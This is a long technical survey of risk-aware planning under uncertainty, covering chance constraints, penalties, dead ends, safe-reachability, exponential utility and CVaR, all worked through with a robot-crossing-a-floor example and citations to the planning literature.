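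Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that passing this test doesn't prove that a plan is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 4.7% and the robot scans. Crossing after "weak" is within that branch's allowance of 33.6%, and crossing after "sound" is within its allowance of 5.5%. But a robot that crosses whichever report it gets has a total risk of 5%, which is over the limit. Each branch passed only because the planner assumed that the other would add no risk, so the planner must still check the complete plan.

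Optimistic estimates also make it unsafe to stop the search early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* describes a case where half of all runs lead to a choice in which one action fails half the time, and the other half lead to certain failure. If RAO\* stops before exploring the second half, it estimates the risk of that action at 1/4, when the true risk is 3/4, above the limit of 2/3.

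The shared allowance also makes the problem harder in theory. With a fixed number of steps, a search can solve an ordinary POMDP in polynomial time because it can plan for each observation separately. Khonji and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is NP-hard even with two steps and a visible state, because the planner has to decide which branches get a share of the risk allowance. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fit a limited capacity. A utility function doesn't make the branches share an allowance. For the constrained problem, Khonji and colleagues also give an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the best deterministic plan in polynomial time, again for a fixed number of steps.

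### The floor under a limit

The table shows the cheapest plans for several limits on the chance of breaking through. A deterministic plan always makes the same choice after the same observations, whereas a randomised plan may choose by tossing a weighted coin.

| Limit | Cheapest deterministic plan | Expected cost | Cheapest randomised plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cross | 1.95 | Cross | 1.95 |
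| 2% | Scan | 2.375 | Cross 1 time in 3, otherwise scan | 2.233 |
| 1% | Scan | 2.375 | Cross 1 time in 9, otherwise scan | 2.328 |
| 0.1% | Detour | 3 | Scan 1 time in 5, otherwise detour | 2.875 |
| 0 | Detour | 3 | Detour | 3 |

Among deterministic plans, the cost of breaking through has little effect on the choice. Under a 1% limit, the robot chooses the scan whenever that cost is below 145, even if it is zero, and under a 0.1% limit it chooses the detour whatever the cost. A designer who can't assign a cost to a collapse can therefore still make the robot careful by setting a limit.

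The randomised plans have a lower expected cost because they use the whole risk allowance. Scanning every time carries a 0.5% risk, which leaves 1.5 percentage points of the 2% limit unused. Crossing with probability $p$ and scanning otherwise has a risk of $0.05p+0.005(1-p)$, which reaches 2% at $p=1/3$.

No utility function makes the robot strictly prefer this mixture to both crossing and scanning. The mixture's expected utility is one third of the value for crossing plus two thirds of the value for scanning, so it can't exceed both. At best all three tie, which happens under exponential utility when $\gamma$ is about 0.044. But a planner with a 2% limit ranks the mixture above scanning and can't cross every time. This ranking violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, under which mixing a plan with a worse one can't improve it.

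Whether a randomised plan is acceptable depends partly on who bears the risk. In a fleet of 300 robots, the mixture sends 100 across unscanned and 200 to scan, for an average risk of 2%. Each of the 100 still faces a 5% risk, and the operator knows which ones they are. Khonji and colleagues suggest that users rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems. A deterministic plan does only 0.142 worse per floor here, but Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues note that the best deterministic plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one.

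### Turning a limit into a penalty

A planner can often replace the constraint with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for each failure. The expected costs on the floor are then $1.95+0.05\lambda$ for crossing, $2.375+0.005\lambda$ for scanning and 3 for the detour. Scanning beats crossing if $0.045\lambda$ is more than 0.425, and it beats the detour if $0.005\lambda$ is less than 0.625. Any penalty between about 9.4 and 125, added to the existing cost of 20 for a collapse, leads the planner to scan, as the constraint does.

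The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the penalty that corresponds to a given limit. For each $\lambda\ge0$, the planner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[C]+\lambda\big(\Pr(\text{failure})-\Delta\big)$$

over all plans, and then picks the $\lambda$ for which this minimum is highest. With a 2% limit, that is $\lambda=9.44$, where crossing and scanning tie and the minimum is 2.233, the cost of the randomised optimum. The multiplier is also the price of the limit. At 9.44, relaxing the limit by one percentage point saves 0.094 per floor. With a 0.1% limit the multiplier is 125, so a designer who asks for 0.1% instead of 1% is acting as if a collapse were many times worse, perhaps without having meant to.

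Dual ascent is a standard way to find the multiplier. The planner raises $\lambda$ when its current plan's risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below, in proportion to the difference. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs*, use dual ascent to avoid choosing the weights on rewards and costs by hand. On the floor with a 2% limit, $\lambda$ rises to about 9.44 and then oscillates. Crossing is 3 percentage points over the limit and scanning is 1.5 points under it, so the planner ends up crossing in a third of the rounds. The average risk over all the rounds meets the limit, but a user who stops the program and keeps the latest plan may get the crossing plan, which has a 5% risk.

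Some deterministic plans are not optimal at any penalty. Suppose the scan costs 1.6 instead of 1, which raises the scanning plan's expected cost to 2.975. Scanning still has the lowest expected cost of any deterministic plan with a risk below 1%. But if a penalty replaces the 1% limit, the robot crosses when the penalty is below 21 and takes the detour when it is above 21. It never scans, because randomizing between crossing and the detour can match scanning's 0.5% risk at a lower expected cost of 2.895. Under exponential utility, the robot also never scans and switches directly from crossing to the detour at $\gamma=0.077$.

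This kind of behaviour underlies a well-known objection to penalties. In *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs*, Undurti and How (2010) found that replacing constraints with large penalties did not lead to good solutions, even in a fairly simple planning problem. They proposed an algorithm that checks the constraint explicitly while the agent acts. In *A Survey on Probabilistic Planning and Temporal Scheduling with Safety Guarantees*, Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet explain that if normal operation carries a small chance of reaching a forbidden state, a very high penalty can stop the agent from making any progress. When the designer lowers the penalty, the agent may switch directly from overcautious to reckless.

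The objection is strongest if the limit is a real requirement, such as a regulator's rule. If the limit only stands in for a judgement about how bad a collapse is, the missing plan's absence doesn't matter, because some other plan is better at every penalty. Even a constrained planner chooses the expensive scan only if it isn't allowed to randomize between plans. With a 1% limit, crossing with probability 1/5 and otherwise taking the detour has an expected cost of 2.79, compared with 2.975 for scanning.

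### When one branch breaks the limit

A limit on an average lets the agent take a large risk after some observations if it takes little after others. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause wheel damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. A sensor reports whether tunnel A is rocky and is right 80% of the time. The expected damage may not exceed 5.

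If the report is "rocky", the expected damage in tunnel A is 8. The best constrained plan still sends the rover in, because the expected damage after the opposite report is only 2 and the average meets the limit of 5 exactly. So in half of all runs, the rover enters a tunnel where the expected damage exceeds the limit, even though a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and found it to be common in the plans they tested. If the rover replans after the "rocky" report with the same limit, the new plan also contradicts the original by sending it into tunnel B.

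An earlier paper, *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011), answers the charge of inconsistency for agents that see the state. It proves that the original plan remains optimal at each later state if the limit is modified. In the cave, the modified limits would be 8 after one report and 2 after the other, and a rover that kept to them would never change its plan. This doesn't answer the complaint about safety, because the user who asked for a limit of 5 may not have wanted a limit of 8 in the worse half of cases.

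Ho and colleagues fix this by reapplying the limit at every belief the agent can reach. The expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must stay within the original limit. They prove that if at least one plan satisfies these limits, some optimal plan is deterministic. In the floor example, the rule prevents the robot from flipping a coin to choose between crossing and scanning, because a robot whose coin came up "cross" would face a 5% risk under a 2% limit. The rule can also be stricter than the user intended. The scanning plan just meets a limit of 0.5%, but after a report of "sound" the risk of crossing is 0.58%, so the rule forces the robot to take the detour.

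Zhitnikov and Indelman make a similar complaint about chance constraints. Suppose the agent must be safe with probability at least 0.7, and three observations are equally likely. If the agent would then be safe with probabilities 0.1, 1 and 1, the average is 0.7 and the plan passes, even though one observation leaves the agent with a 90% chance of being unsafe. Their alternative requires every belief along the way to reach a chosen level of safety in at least a chosen share of the possible futures.

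Another objection to an ordinary chance constraint is that it gets harder to satisfy as the plan gets longer. If each step has an independent risk of 0.1%, a 1% limit allows 10 steps but not 11. But a limit on the risk of a whole mission should get harder to satisfy as the mission gets longer. A separate limit on the risk at each belief doesn't limit the total. An agent that is 99% safe at each of 100 steps will fail in about 63% of runs if the risks are independent.

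### What a limit gives the designer, and what it leaves out

The best argument for a limit is that other people can understand and check it. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) makes this case for chance constraints, noting that industries such as aviation and finance already state their requirements as target failure probabilities. Its planner trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the belief, and the network guides a tree search towards actions that meet the target. In tests that included aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage, the planner reached a target level of safety without tuning penalties against rewards.

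An inspector can audit a hard constraint by counting failures. If 1,000 robots scan and follow the report, the inspector can expect about five collapses and can compare the count with the ten that a 1% limit allows. Nobody can audit a risk parameter of 0.1 this way. This advantage of hard constraints is smaller for very strict limits, because an inspector would need about three million flights without a failure to confirm a limit of 0.0001% with 95% confidence.

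Before deployment, a planner can check the limit only against its model, so errors in the model can lead to violations. If 15% of floors are weak instead of 5%, the scanning plan breaks through 1.5% of the time and violates a 1% limit that it satisfied under the model. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem for robots whose true dynamics are unknown. Its limit applies to the average over planning problems drawn from the same source, not to each problem. A robot that fails 10% of the time in a tenth of all buildings and never in the rest would therefore satisfy a 1% limit.

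A limit may also leave the robot with no plan. If the detour is blocked and the robot has to get past, every remaining plan has a 5% risk, so no plan meets a 1% limit. A planner with a utility function would cross. Reporting that no plan is safe enough is useful if an operator can help, but an unattended robot still has to do something. Khonji and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the most rewarding actions use up the whole risk allowance before the end of the run. They let the plan stop early and switch to a safe manoeuvre, such as an underwater glider floating to the surface.

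A constrained planner has no reason to reduce risk that is already within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the scan costs only 0.58. Scanning then has an expected cost of 1.955, compared with 1.95 for crossing, so the planner crosses to save 0.005, even though scanning would cut the risk by 90%. Even a slightly risk-averse utility function, such as the exponential with $\gamma=0.01$, would make the robot scan.

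Utility functions account for how bad a failure is, though sometimes too strongly. On the floor where breaking through costs 1,901, the risk is only 0.05%, so a 1% limit allows the robot to cross. An exponential planner with $\gamma=0.1$ takes the detour, but it would also accept a guaranteed cost of up to about 1,825 to avoid crossing. Few designers would endorse that for a risk of 1 in 2,000.

The usual worry about utility functions is that a robot maximizing one will give up safety for a large enough saving. With $\gamma=0.1$, the robot scans if the detour costs 3. If the detour costs more than about 7.7, it crosses without scanning and accepts a 5% chance of breaking through. A 1% limit on that chance would rule this out whatever the detour cost. The trade may be reasonable if the robot might damage only itself, but the designer may not want the robot to make it if people are standing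 under the floor.

Keeping within a limit can reduce reward, and partial observability reduces it further. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares policies in a grid with unsafe cells and a limit of about 0.692 on expected cost. The approximately best constrained policy earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. Without the constraint, the reward rose by 14% to 3.898 and the cost nearly doubled to 1.302. An agent that could see its true position earned 4.162 within the same limit. Uncertainty about position reduced the reward more than the limit did, and it made the agent keep to the edge of the grid instead of using the central corridor.

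Given these figures, a planner that subtracted a penalty for each unit of cost would need a penalty of at least 0.76 per unit to choose the constrained policy over the unconstrained one. If the designer thinks that penalty is far too high or too low, the limit is probably wrong.

### Combining an objective with a guarantee

Several formulations limit the chance of a low total payoff instead of the chance of a bad event. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues maximise the expected payoff among all plans whose payoff reaches a threshold with at least a given probability. They compare a 1% chance of winning 10,000 with a 99% chance of winning 100. The first gamble has a slightly higher mean, 100 against 99, but a requirement to win something at least half the time would rule it out.

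Suppose the total cost must stay within 5 with a probability of at least 99%. The scanning plan does so 99.5% of the time, and its average cost of 2.375 is lower than the detour's, so the robot scans. Under the step utility with the same budget, the robot took the detour, because the detour was certain to stay within budget and the step utility ignores average cost. If the required probability were 99.9%, the robot would take the detour under the constraint too.

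To solve such a problem, the planner can add the running total to the state and treat a final total that misses the threshold as a failure. RAO\* could then handle it, but Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues prefer a method that allows randomised plans and can stop at any time. Its initial risk estimate treats every run as missing the threshold, and it lowers that estimate only when simulations produce enough successful runs. Stopping early therefore leaves the estimate too high. The method assumes that the agent can observe its rewards, so it would not apply to the robot with hidden suspension damage.

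*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise aims to satisfy the constraint whenever the search stops. When its tree search discards a dangerous action, it also removes that action's results from the averages higher up the tree. Otherwise, the averages used to evaluate a safe first step would include results from dangerous later actions that the agent will never take.

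Ayton and Williams's *Vulcan* (2018) falls between a fixed risk limit and a utility function, for agents that see the state. The permitted risk depends on the reward, so an agent may take more risk when it has more to gain. The designer still sets a maximum probability of failure for each level of reward, and can choose a level above which the permitted risk stops rising.

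## How does it differ from planning to reach a goal safely?

A goal-based planner judges a plan by whether the agent completes a task, such as getting to the far side of the floor. A planner with a utility function judges it only by total cost, so the cost the designer assigns to failure determines how much failure matters. The difference is greatest when the agent can get permanently stuck. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal.

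Suppose breaking through the floor is a dead end, so the robot is stuck there forever instead of being repaired. The robot then reaches the far side with probability 0.95 if it crosses, 0.995 if it scans and follows the report, and 1 if it takes the detour.

| Objective | What the designer specifies | Effect of a possible dead end | Choice on this floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum expected cost | Goal, costs | Makes the expected cost infinite | Detour |
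| Minimum expected cost with a penalty | Goal, costs, penalty for a dead end | Adds the penalty times its probability | Depends on the penalty |
| Maximum probability of reaching the goal | Goal | Lowers the probability | Detour |
| Reaching the goal with probability one at least cost | Goal, costs | Rules the plan out | Detour |
| Safe-reachability | Goal, unsafe states, two thresholds | Allowed within the thresholds | Any plan that meets the thresholds |
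| Reaching the goal within a budget | Goal, costs, budget | Counts the same as overspending | Cross with a budget of 2, detour with 3 or more |
| Expected utility | Costs, including one for getting stuck, and $U$ | Counts through its cost | Depends on that cost and $U$ |

### Minimum cost and the price of a dead end

If every action has a positive cost, a stuck robot's total cost grows forever, so any plan that might lead to a dead end has an infinite expected cost. This works well on the floor, where the detour is safe. But if the detour is blocked, every plan has an infinite expected cost and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

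Kolobov and colleagues offer two remedies for agents that can see the state. One is a finite penalty $D$ for reaching a dead end. In their example, a traveller with a ticket for a concert in another city can take either a cheap flight with a risky connection or an expensive private jet. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight may be the better choice. For the robot on the floor, the expected costs are $1+0.05D$ for crossing, $2.28+0.005D$ for scanning and 3 for the detour. The robot crosses if $D$ is below about 28, scans if $D$ is between 28 and 144, and takes the detour if $D$ is above 144.

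A simple penalty can make a state with some chance of success look worse than a dead end, because the agent may incur the cost of an attempt and then the penalty as well. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur a penalty of $D$ whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least $D$. If $D$ were below about 1.05, the robot would not try to cross.

The other remedy gives dead ends an infinite penalty, as when planning an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end means death. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then breaks ties by choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost over successful runs. Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty gives the same plans, and in the floor example any penalty above 144 is enough. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty in general, but 500 worked on all 21 of their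 test problems. With that value, the planner ran at least ten times as fast as with the infinite penalty.

With a smaller penalty, plans that differ greatly in reliability can have the same expected cost. In their example, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, and another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the penalty $D$ is 4, both have an expected cost of 3. A strictly convex utility function favours the reliable action, because its total cost is always 3 while the other's is 1 or 5. The designer still has to choose $D$, because a utility function can make the planner more averse to a dead end but doesn't determine the dead end's cost.

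### Maximum probability and certainty

If the planner maximises the probability of reaching the goal, the designer has to specify only the goal, not a penalty for failure. However, the planner then ignores cost completely. It would take a detour with a cost of 1,000 to raise the chance of success from 99.5% to 100%.

Hidden states also make this objective much harder to compute. If the agent sees the state, a planner can find the highest probability in polynomial time. If it doesn't, and the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always approximate that probability even to within 1/3. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) credits this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) instead computes upper and lower bounds on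 the probability. Its search beat existing methods on almost all of the paper's benchmarks, but the impossibility result means that no method can guarantee close bounds on every problem.

It is easier to decide whether the agent can reach the goal with probability one, called almost-sure reachability. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are, and a finite POMDP has only finitely many sets of possible states. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) uses this to find the plan with the lowest expected cost among those certain to succeed. Its algorithm first identifies the sets of possible states from which some policy is certain to reach the goal. It then minimises expected cost using only actions that keep the agent in one of these sets, whatever it observes next.

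In the floor example, the robot must not cross while the floor could still be weak. The scanner misses 10% of weak floors, so a report of "sound" never rules out a weak floor. Scanning is therefore useless, and the robot takes the detour. If the scanner never missed a weak floor but still gave false alarms 10% of the time, the robot could cross after every report of "sound". Scanning would then have an expected cost of 2.29, which is lower than the detour's.

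If all costs are positive, this objective is the same as minimum expected cost, because a plan that might never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost. A planner can approximate the lowest expected cost to any desired accuracy, but the number of steps it must consider can grow double-exponentially with the number of states. If some costs are negative, the approximation problem is undecidable.

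### Safe-reachability

Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, allow some risk of failure. The designer names the goal states and the unsafe states and sets two tolerances, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The agent must arrive at a belief in which

$$\Pr(\text{goal})>1-\delta_1$$

and at every belief along the way, the probability of being in an unsafe state must be below $\delta_2$. A policy is valid only if this holds for every sequence of observations that the agent might receive. This is stricter than an ordinary chance constraint, which averages over the observations.

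The motivating example is a robot that has to pick up a cup with a probability of success above 0.8 and a probability of collision below 0.2. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right hand with probability 0.85, and each causes a collision with probability 0.1. Whatever the reward for success and the penalty for a collision, a reward-maximising planner chooses the left hand. So does a planner that limits the average risk to 0.2. But if the robot uses its left hand and then sees no cup in it, the probability of success falls to 0.72 and the probability of a collision rises to 0.28. Only the right hand satisfies both thresholds after every observation.

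Wang and colleagues conclude that their objective can give a better guarantee of safety and success than constrained or risk-sensitive POMDPs. Their example doesn't really support this, because the left hand succeeds more often and causes no more collisions. Even if the robot could always detect the 5% of cases in which the right hand achieves nothing, and try again, its overall chance of success after starting with the right hand would be at most 89.5%. The left hand fails the requirement only because the robot might learn that the attempt had probably gone wrong. The same action would meet the requirement if the sensor gave no information.

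The floor example shows the same effect. Suppose the goal probability must be above 0.9 and the probability of being stuck below 0.1. If the robot can't tell whether it has broken through, crossing is valid, because the robot's final belief gives a probability of 0.95 to being on the far side. If the designer adds a sensor that detects a fall, crossing becomes invalid, because in 5% of runs the robot knows that it is stuck, even though the floor is no more dangerous than before. A requirement on every final belief makes sense if someone will rely on the robot's confidence that it has finished the task, but it is a poor measure of how often the robot is harmed.

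Wang, Newaz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives* that this limit, like others that apply to each belief separately, doesn't cap the risk of the whole run.

### Bounded policy synthesis

Because the general problem is undecidable, the 2018 method limits the number of steps. It uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions.

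1. The planner writes the problem as a formula. The formula fixes the initial belief, links each belief to the next by Bayes' rule, and requires the agent to reach a goal belief within $k$ steps through safe beliefs only.
2. The solver looks for actions and observations that satisfy the formula. The result is a plan for one sequence of observations, which may be a lucky one.
3. Working backwards from the last step, the planner considers every other observation the agent could have received and calls itself to find a valid continuation.
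4. If some observation has no valid continuation, the planner adds a condition that excludes all plans with the same beginning, and the solver tries again.
5. If no plan of length $k$ remains, the planner increases $k$ by one, up to the limit.

The method saves solver calls by fixing the actions before branching on the observations. With $|A|$ actions, $|\Omega|$ observations and $h$ steps, an exhaustive search might need on the order of $(|A||\Omega|)^h$ calls. This method needs on the order of $I|\Omega|^h$, where $I$ is the number of rounds of finding a candidate and checking its branches. It works best with many actions and few observations.

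In the case study, a PR2 robot has to cross a kitchen and pick up a cup without hitting obstacles in unknown positions. The model divides the kitchen into 24 cells. The robot can move or look in four directions and pick up the cup with either hand, and it has at most 20 steps. Moves can fail, and looking can miss an obstacle or detect one that isn't there. In the largest test, the planner checked about 120 of more than $10^{21}$ plans. Computation time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

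In a later test with 36 regions, the method handled at most four obstacles within 30 minutes. The 2021 version handled seven by planning for only a sample of the possible observations and replanning if one outside the sample occurred. Its probability of failing to complete the task safely, as defined by the two thresholds, is no higher than its probability of replanning. In the seven-obstacle tests, the limit on the probability of replanning was 0.9, so the guarantee covered only 10% of runs.

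### Ranking the plans that pass

A yes-or-no requirement separates valid plans from invalid ones but doesn't rank the valid ones. If the robot can't detect a fall and the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1, crossing, scanning and taking the detour are all valid, so the planner may return any of them, while a utility function ranks all three.

*Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs With Boolean and Quantitative Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2019) adds a reward to rank the valid plans. Its planner starts with any valid plan and improves it repeatedly, using only continuations that keep it valid. In a test, a Fetch robot had to pick up a can in an office and, if possible, avoid two areas marked with red tape. The original method's plan went through both areas, while the improved plan avoided them.

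The robot ran the improved plan ten times and entered an unsafe state once, after the sensors missed a wet-floor sign. Wang and colleagues say the risk was still below the threshold, but ten runs are too few to confirm this. With one failure in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 0.3% to 45%.

In a simulated game of tag, a standard reward-maximising planner never reached a belief that gave it more than a 0.539 chance of tagging the target. The new planner guaranteed a belief of at least 0.6. A designer who needs that level of confidence can specify it directly instead of adjusting rewards until the planner reaches it.

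The budget criterion of Hou and colleagues ranks plans by the probability of reaching the goal within budget, which combines the task and its cost in a single number. Under this criterion, a robot that gets stuck scores no worse than one that arrives slightly over budget.

Suppose the robot must open a stiff door beyond the floor. Each push costs 1 and opens the door with probability 0.2, independently of earlier pushes. The robot can also ram the door, which costs 1 and either opens it, with probability 0.7, or jams it forever. A planner that minimises expected cost, or requires certain success, keeps pushing. With a budget of 5, the best plan is to push up to four times and then ram the door. This succeeds with probability 0.877, compared with 0.672 for five pushes, but it jams the door in 12% of runs. The plan makes sense only if a jammed door is no worse than one that is still closed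 when the budget runs out.

### When exponential utility becomes infinite

If the robot can only push the door, it succeeds eventually with probability one, at an expected cost of 5. It needs exactly $n$ pushes with probability $0.2\times0.8^{n-1}$, so the expected exponential utility is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}0.2\times0.8^{n-1}e^{\gamma n}=\frac{0.2\,e^{\gamma}}{1-0.8\,e^{\gamma}}\qquad\text{if }0.8\,e^{\gamma}<1$$

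Each further push is 0.8 times as likely to be needed, but its outcome is weighted $e^\gamma$ times as heavily. Once $\gamma$ reaches $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.223, the weight grows at least as fast as the probability falls, so the sum is infinite. The certainty equivalent remains modest even just below this threshold. It is 6.5 at $\gamma=0.1$, 11.8 at $\gamma=0.2$ and 19.9 at $\gamma=0.22$.

A planner cannot tell good plans from bad ones if their values are infinite. Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, give an example with two actions that each reach the goal with probability 0.5 per attempt. One costs 1 per attempt and the other costs 2. With the utility function $2^C$, both have an infinite expected utility, so the planner rates them equally, even though one costs twice as much for any given number of attempts.

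Limiting the number of attempts makes the values finite but not sensible. Suppose the robot can abandon the task at any time for a fixed cost of 1,000, and $\gamma=0.25$. If it pushes once, then gives up when the door stays closed, it incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.2 and 1,001 with probability 0.8. The certainty equivalent is about 1,000.1, which is more than the cost of giving up immediately, so the robot never pushes. It makes the same choice however high the cost of giving up is. Yet if it kept pushing, the chance of needing more than 1,000 pushes would be about 1 in $10^{97}$.

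### Conditions for finite values

Liu and Koenig look for conditions that prevent this, for agents that see the state. Restated for non-negative costs, their main results are:

- If $U$ is bounded, every expected utility is finite. The budget criterion is therefore safe from this problem.
- If $U$ grows no faster than a straight line, the best value is finite as long as some policy has a finite expected cost from every state.
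- If $U$ grows no faster than $e^{\gamma C}$ for some positive $\gamma$, the best value is finite as long as some policy has a finite expected value of $e^{\gamma C}$ from every state.

For the door, the squared cost satisfies the exponential condition with $\gamma=0.1$ and has a certainty equivalent of 6.7. The piecewise-linear function $C+2\max(0,C-5)$ satisfies the linear condition and has a certainty equivalent of 6.1. These conditions also apply when states are hidden, because the proof only requires comparing $U$ with a faster-growing function whose expected value is finite.

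Mixing costs and gains creates another problem, since the total may never settle. An agent that alternately gains 1 and loses 1 forever has no final total. Liu and Koenig prove that, for any utility function, the best expected utility exists and is finite if no policy can accumulate unlimited gains and at least one policy has limited losses. Problems whose runs must end within a fixed number of steps meet both conditions. For exponential utility under weaker conditions, they prove that the values exist for policies that use the same rule at every step, and conjecture that they exist for all policies.

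Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, give a test for whether a fixed policy's expected exponential utility can be finite in a problem with many states. The test uses a matrix of the transition probabilities between unfinished states, each multiplied by $e^{\gamma c}$, where $c$ is the cost of that transition. The utility can be finite only if every eigenvalue of this matrix has absolute value below 1. For the door, the matrix is the single number $0.8e^\gamma$. When the best value is finite, some policy that uses the same rule at every step is optimal, and a linear program can find it.

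Su and colleagues also warn against replacing a random ending with a discount factor. In a risk-neutral problem, a penalty of 1 at every step forever with a discount factor of 0.8 is equivalent to pushing the door, because both have an expected total of 5. But the substitution removes the risk of a long run, since the discounted total is always exactly 5 and its certainty equivalent is therefore 5 at every $\gamma$.

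Their results don't cover hidden states, which can make the expected exponential utility infinite at a much lower $\gamma$. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the door is rusty, in which case each push opens it with probability only 0.05. The expected cost of pushing until it opens rises only from 5 to 5.15. But the expected exponential utility becomes infinite once $\gamma$ reaches $\ln(1/0.95)$, or about 0.051, because a 1% chance of an infinite value makes the average infinite.

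## Do tail-risk measures serve safety better than utility functions?

A tail-risk measure scores a plan by its worst outcomes. The most common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. CVaR is easier to explain than a utility function, and changing the units of cost doesn't change the choice of plan. But it ignores differences in severity that a utility function would count, and a planner that applies it to the total cost may abandon its plan partway through. The usual remedy, iterated CVaR, makes the plan consistent but makes $\alpha$ hard to interpret.

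### The average of the worst outcomes

If the robot crosses the floor, the worst half of its runs consists of the 5% that cost 20 and another 45% that cost 1. Their average cost is (0.05 × 20 + 0.45 × 1)/0.5 = 2.9. The table gives the CVaR of each plan.

| $\alpha$ | Cross | Scan, then follow the report | Detour | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 3 | Cross |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 3 | Scan |
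| 0.05 | 20 | 5.70 | 3 | Detour |

CVaR equals the average cost when $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst possible cost as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The robot crosses if $\alpha$ is above 0.575, scans if it is between 0.375 and 0.575, and takes the detour if it is below 0.375.

A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev shows how CVaR relates to utility functions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_w\Big\{w+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-w)\big]\Big\}$$

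For a fixed $w$, the expression in braces is the expected value of a piecewise-linear utility function that bends at $w$. But the best $w$ depends on the plan, so the planner evaluates each plan with a different utility function. At $\alpha=0.5$, the best $w$ is 1 for crossing, 2 for scanning and 3 for the detour.

No single utility function gives the same rankings as CVaR. At $\alpha=0.575$, crossing and scanning both have a CVaR of 2.65, which is better than the detour's. Tossing a coin to choose between crossing and scanning has a CVaR of 3.02, which is worse than the detour's. Under any expected utility that ranks crossing and scanning equally and above the detour, the coin toss would be as good as either plan and so would also beat the detour.

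Within the tail, CVaR is risk-neutral. The floor with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a cost of 1,901 has the same mean as the original floor and the same CVaR at every $\alpha$ of 0.05 or above (20 at $\alpha=0.05$). The exponential planner with $\gamma=0.1$ errs in the opposite direction, since it would accept a guaranteed cost of about 1,825 to avoid the riskier floor. For CVaR to distinguish a repair from a catastrophe, the designer has to choose an $\alpha$ close to the probability of the catastrophe.

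CVaR can also be read as the expected cost under an adversary that may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$ without penalty, whereas the adversary behind the entropic risk is penalized for every distortion. At $\alpha=0.5$, the CVaR adversary can double the chance of a weak floor from 5% to 10%, which gives crossing an expected cost of 2.9. If the true chance is 15%, the expected cost is 3.85, which exceeds the CVaR. The entropic bound at $\gamma=0.1$ loosens to 4.20 but still holds.

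### The case for coherent measures

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it may cause. They argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit must meet six conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** a robot that costs at least as much in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
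- **Translation invariance:** a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every cost by a number multiplies the deposit by that number.
- **Subadditivity:** two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- **Comonotone additivity:** if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposits add up exactly.
- **Law invariance:** only the probabilities of the costs matter, not which events cause them.

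Measures that meet the first four are "coherent", a term from finance. CVaR meets all six, as do the plain average and the worst case. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of tail-risk measures, also lists as coherent the entropic value at risk, which is related to the entropic risk.

Value at risk, the level that costs exceed with probability at most $\alpha$, is not subadditive. Limiting it is the same as placing a chance constraint on high costs. Value at risk also ignores how far costs go beyond the level. At $\alpha=0.05$, the value at risk of crossing is 1, because only 5% of runs cost more, so a planner using it would cross. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

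The entropic risk satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. It is not positively homogeneous because the effect of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the costs.

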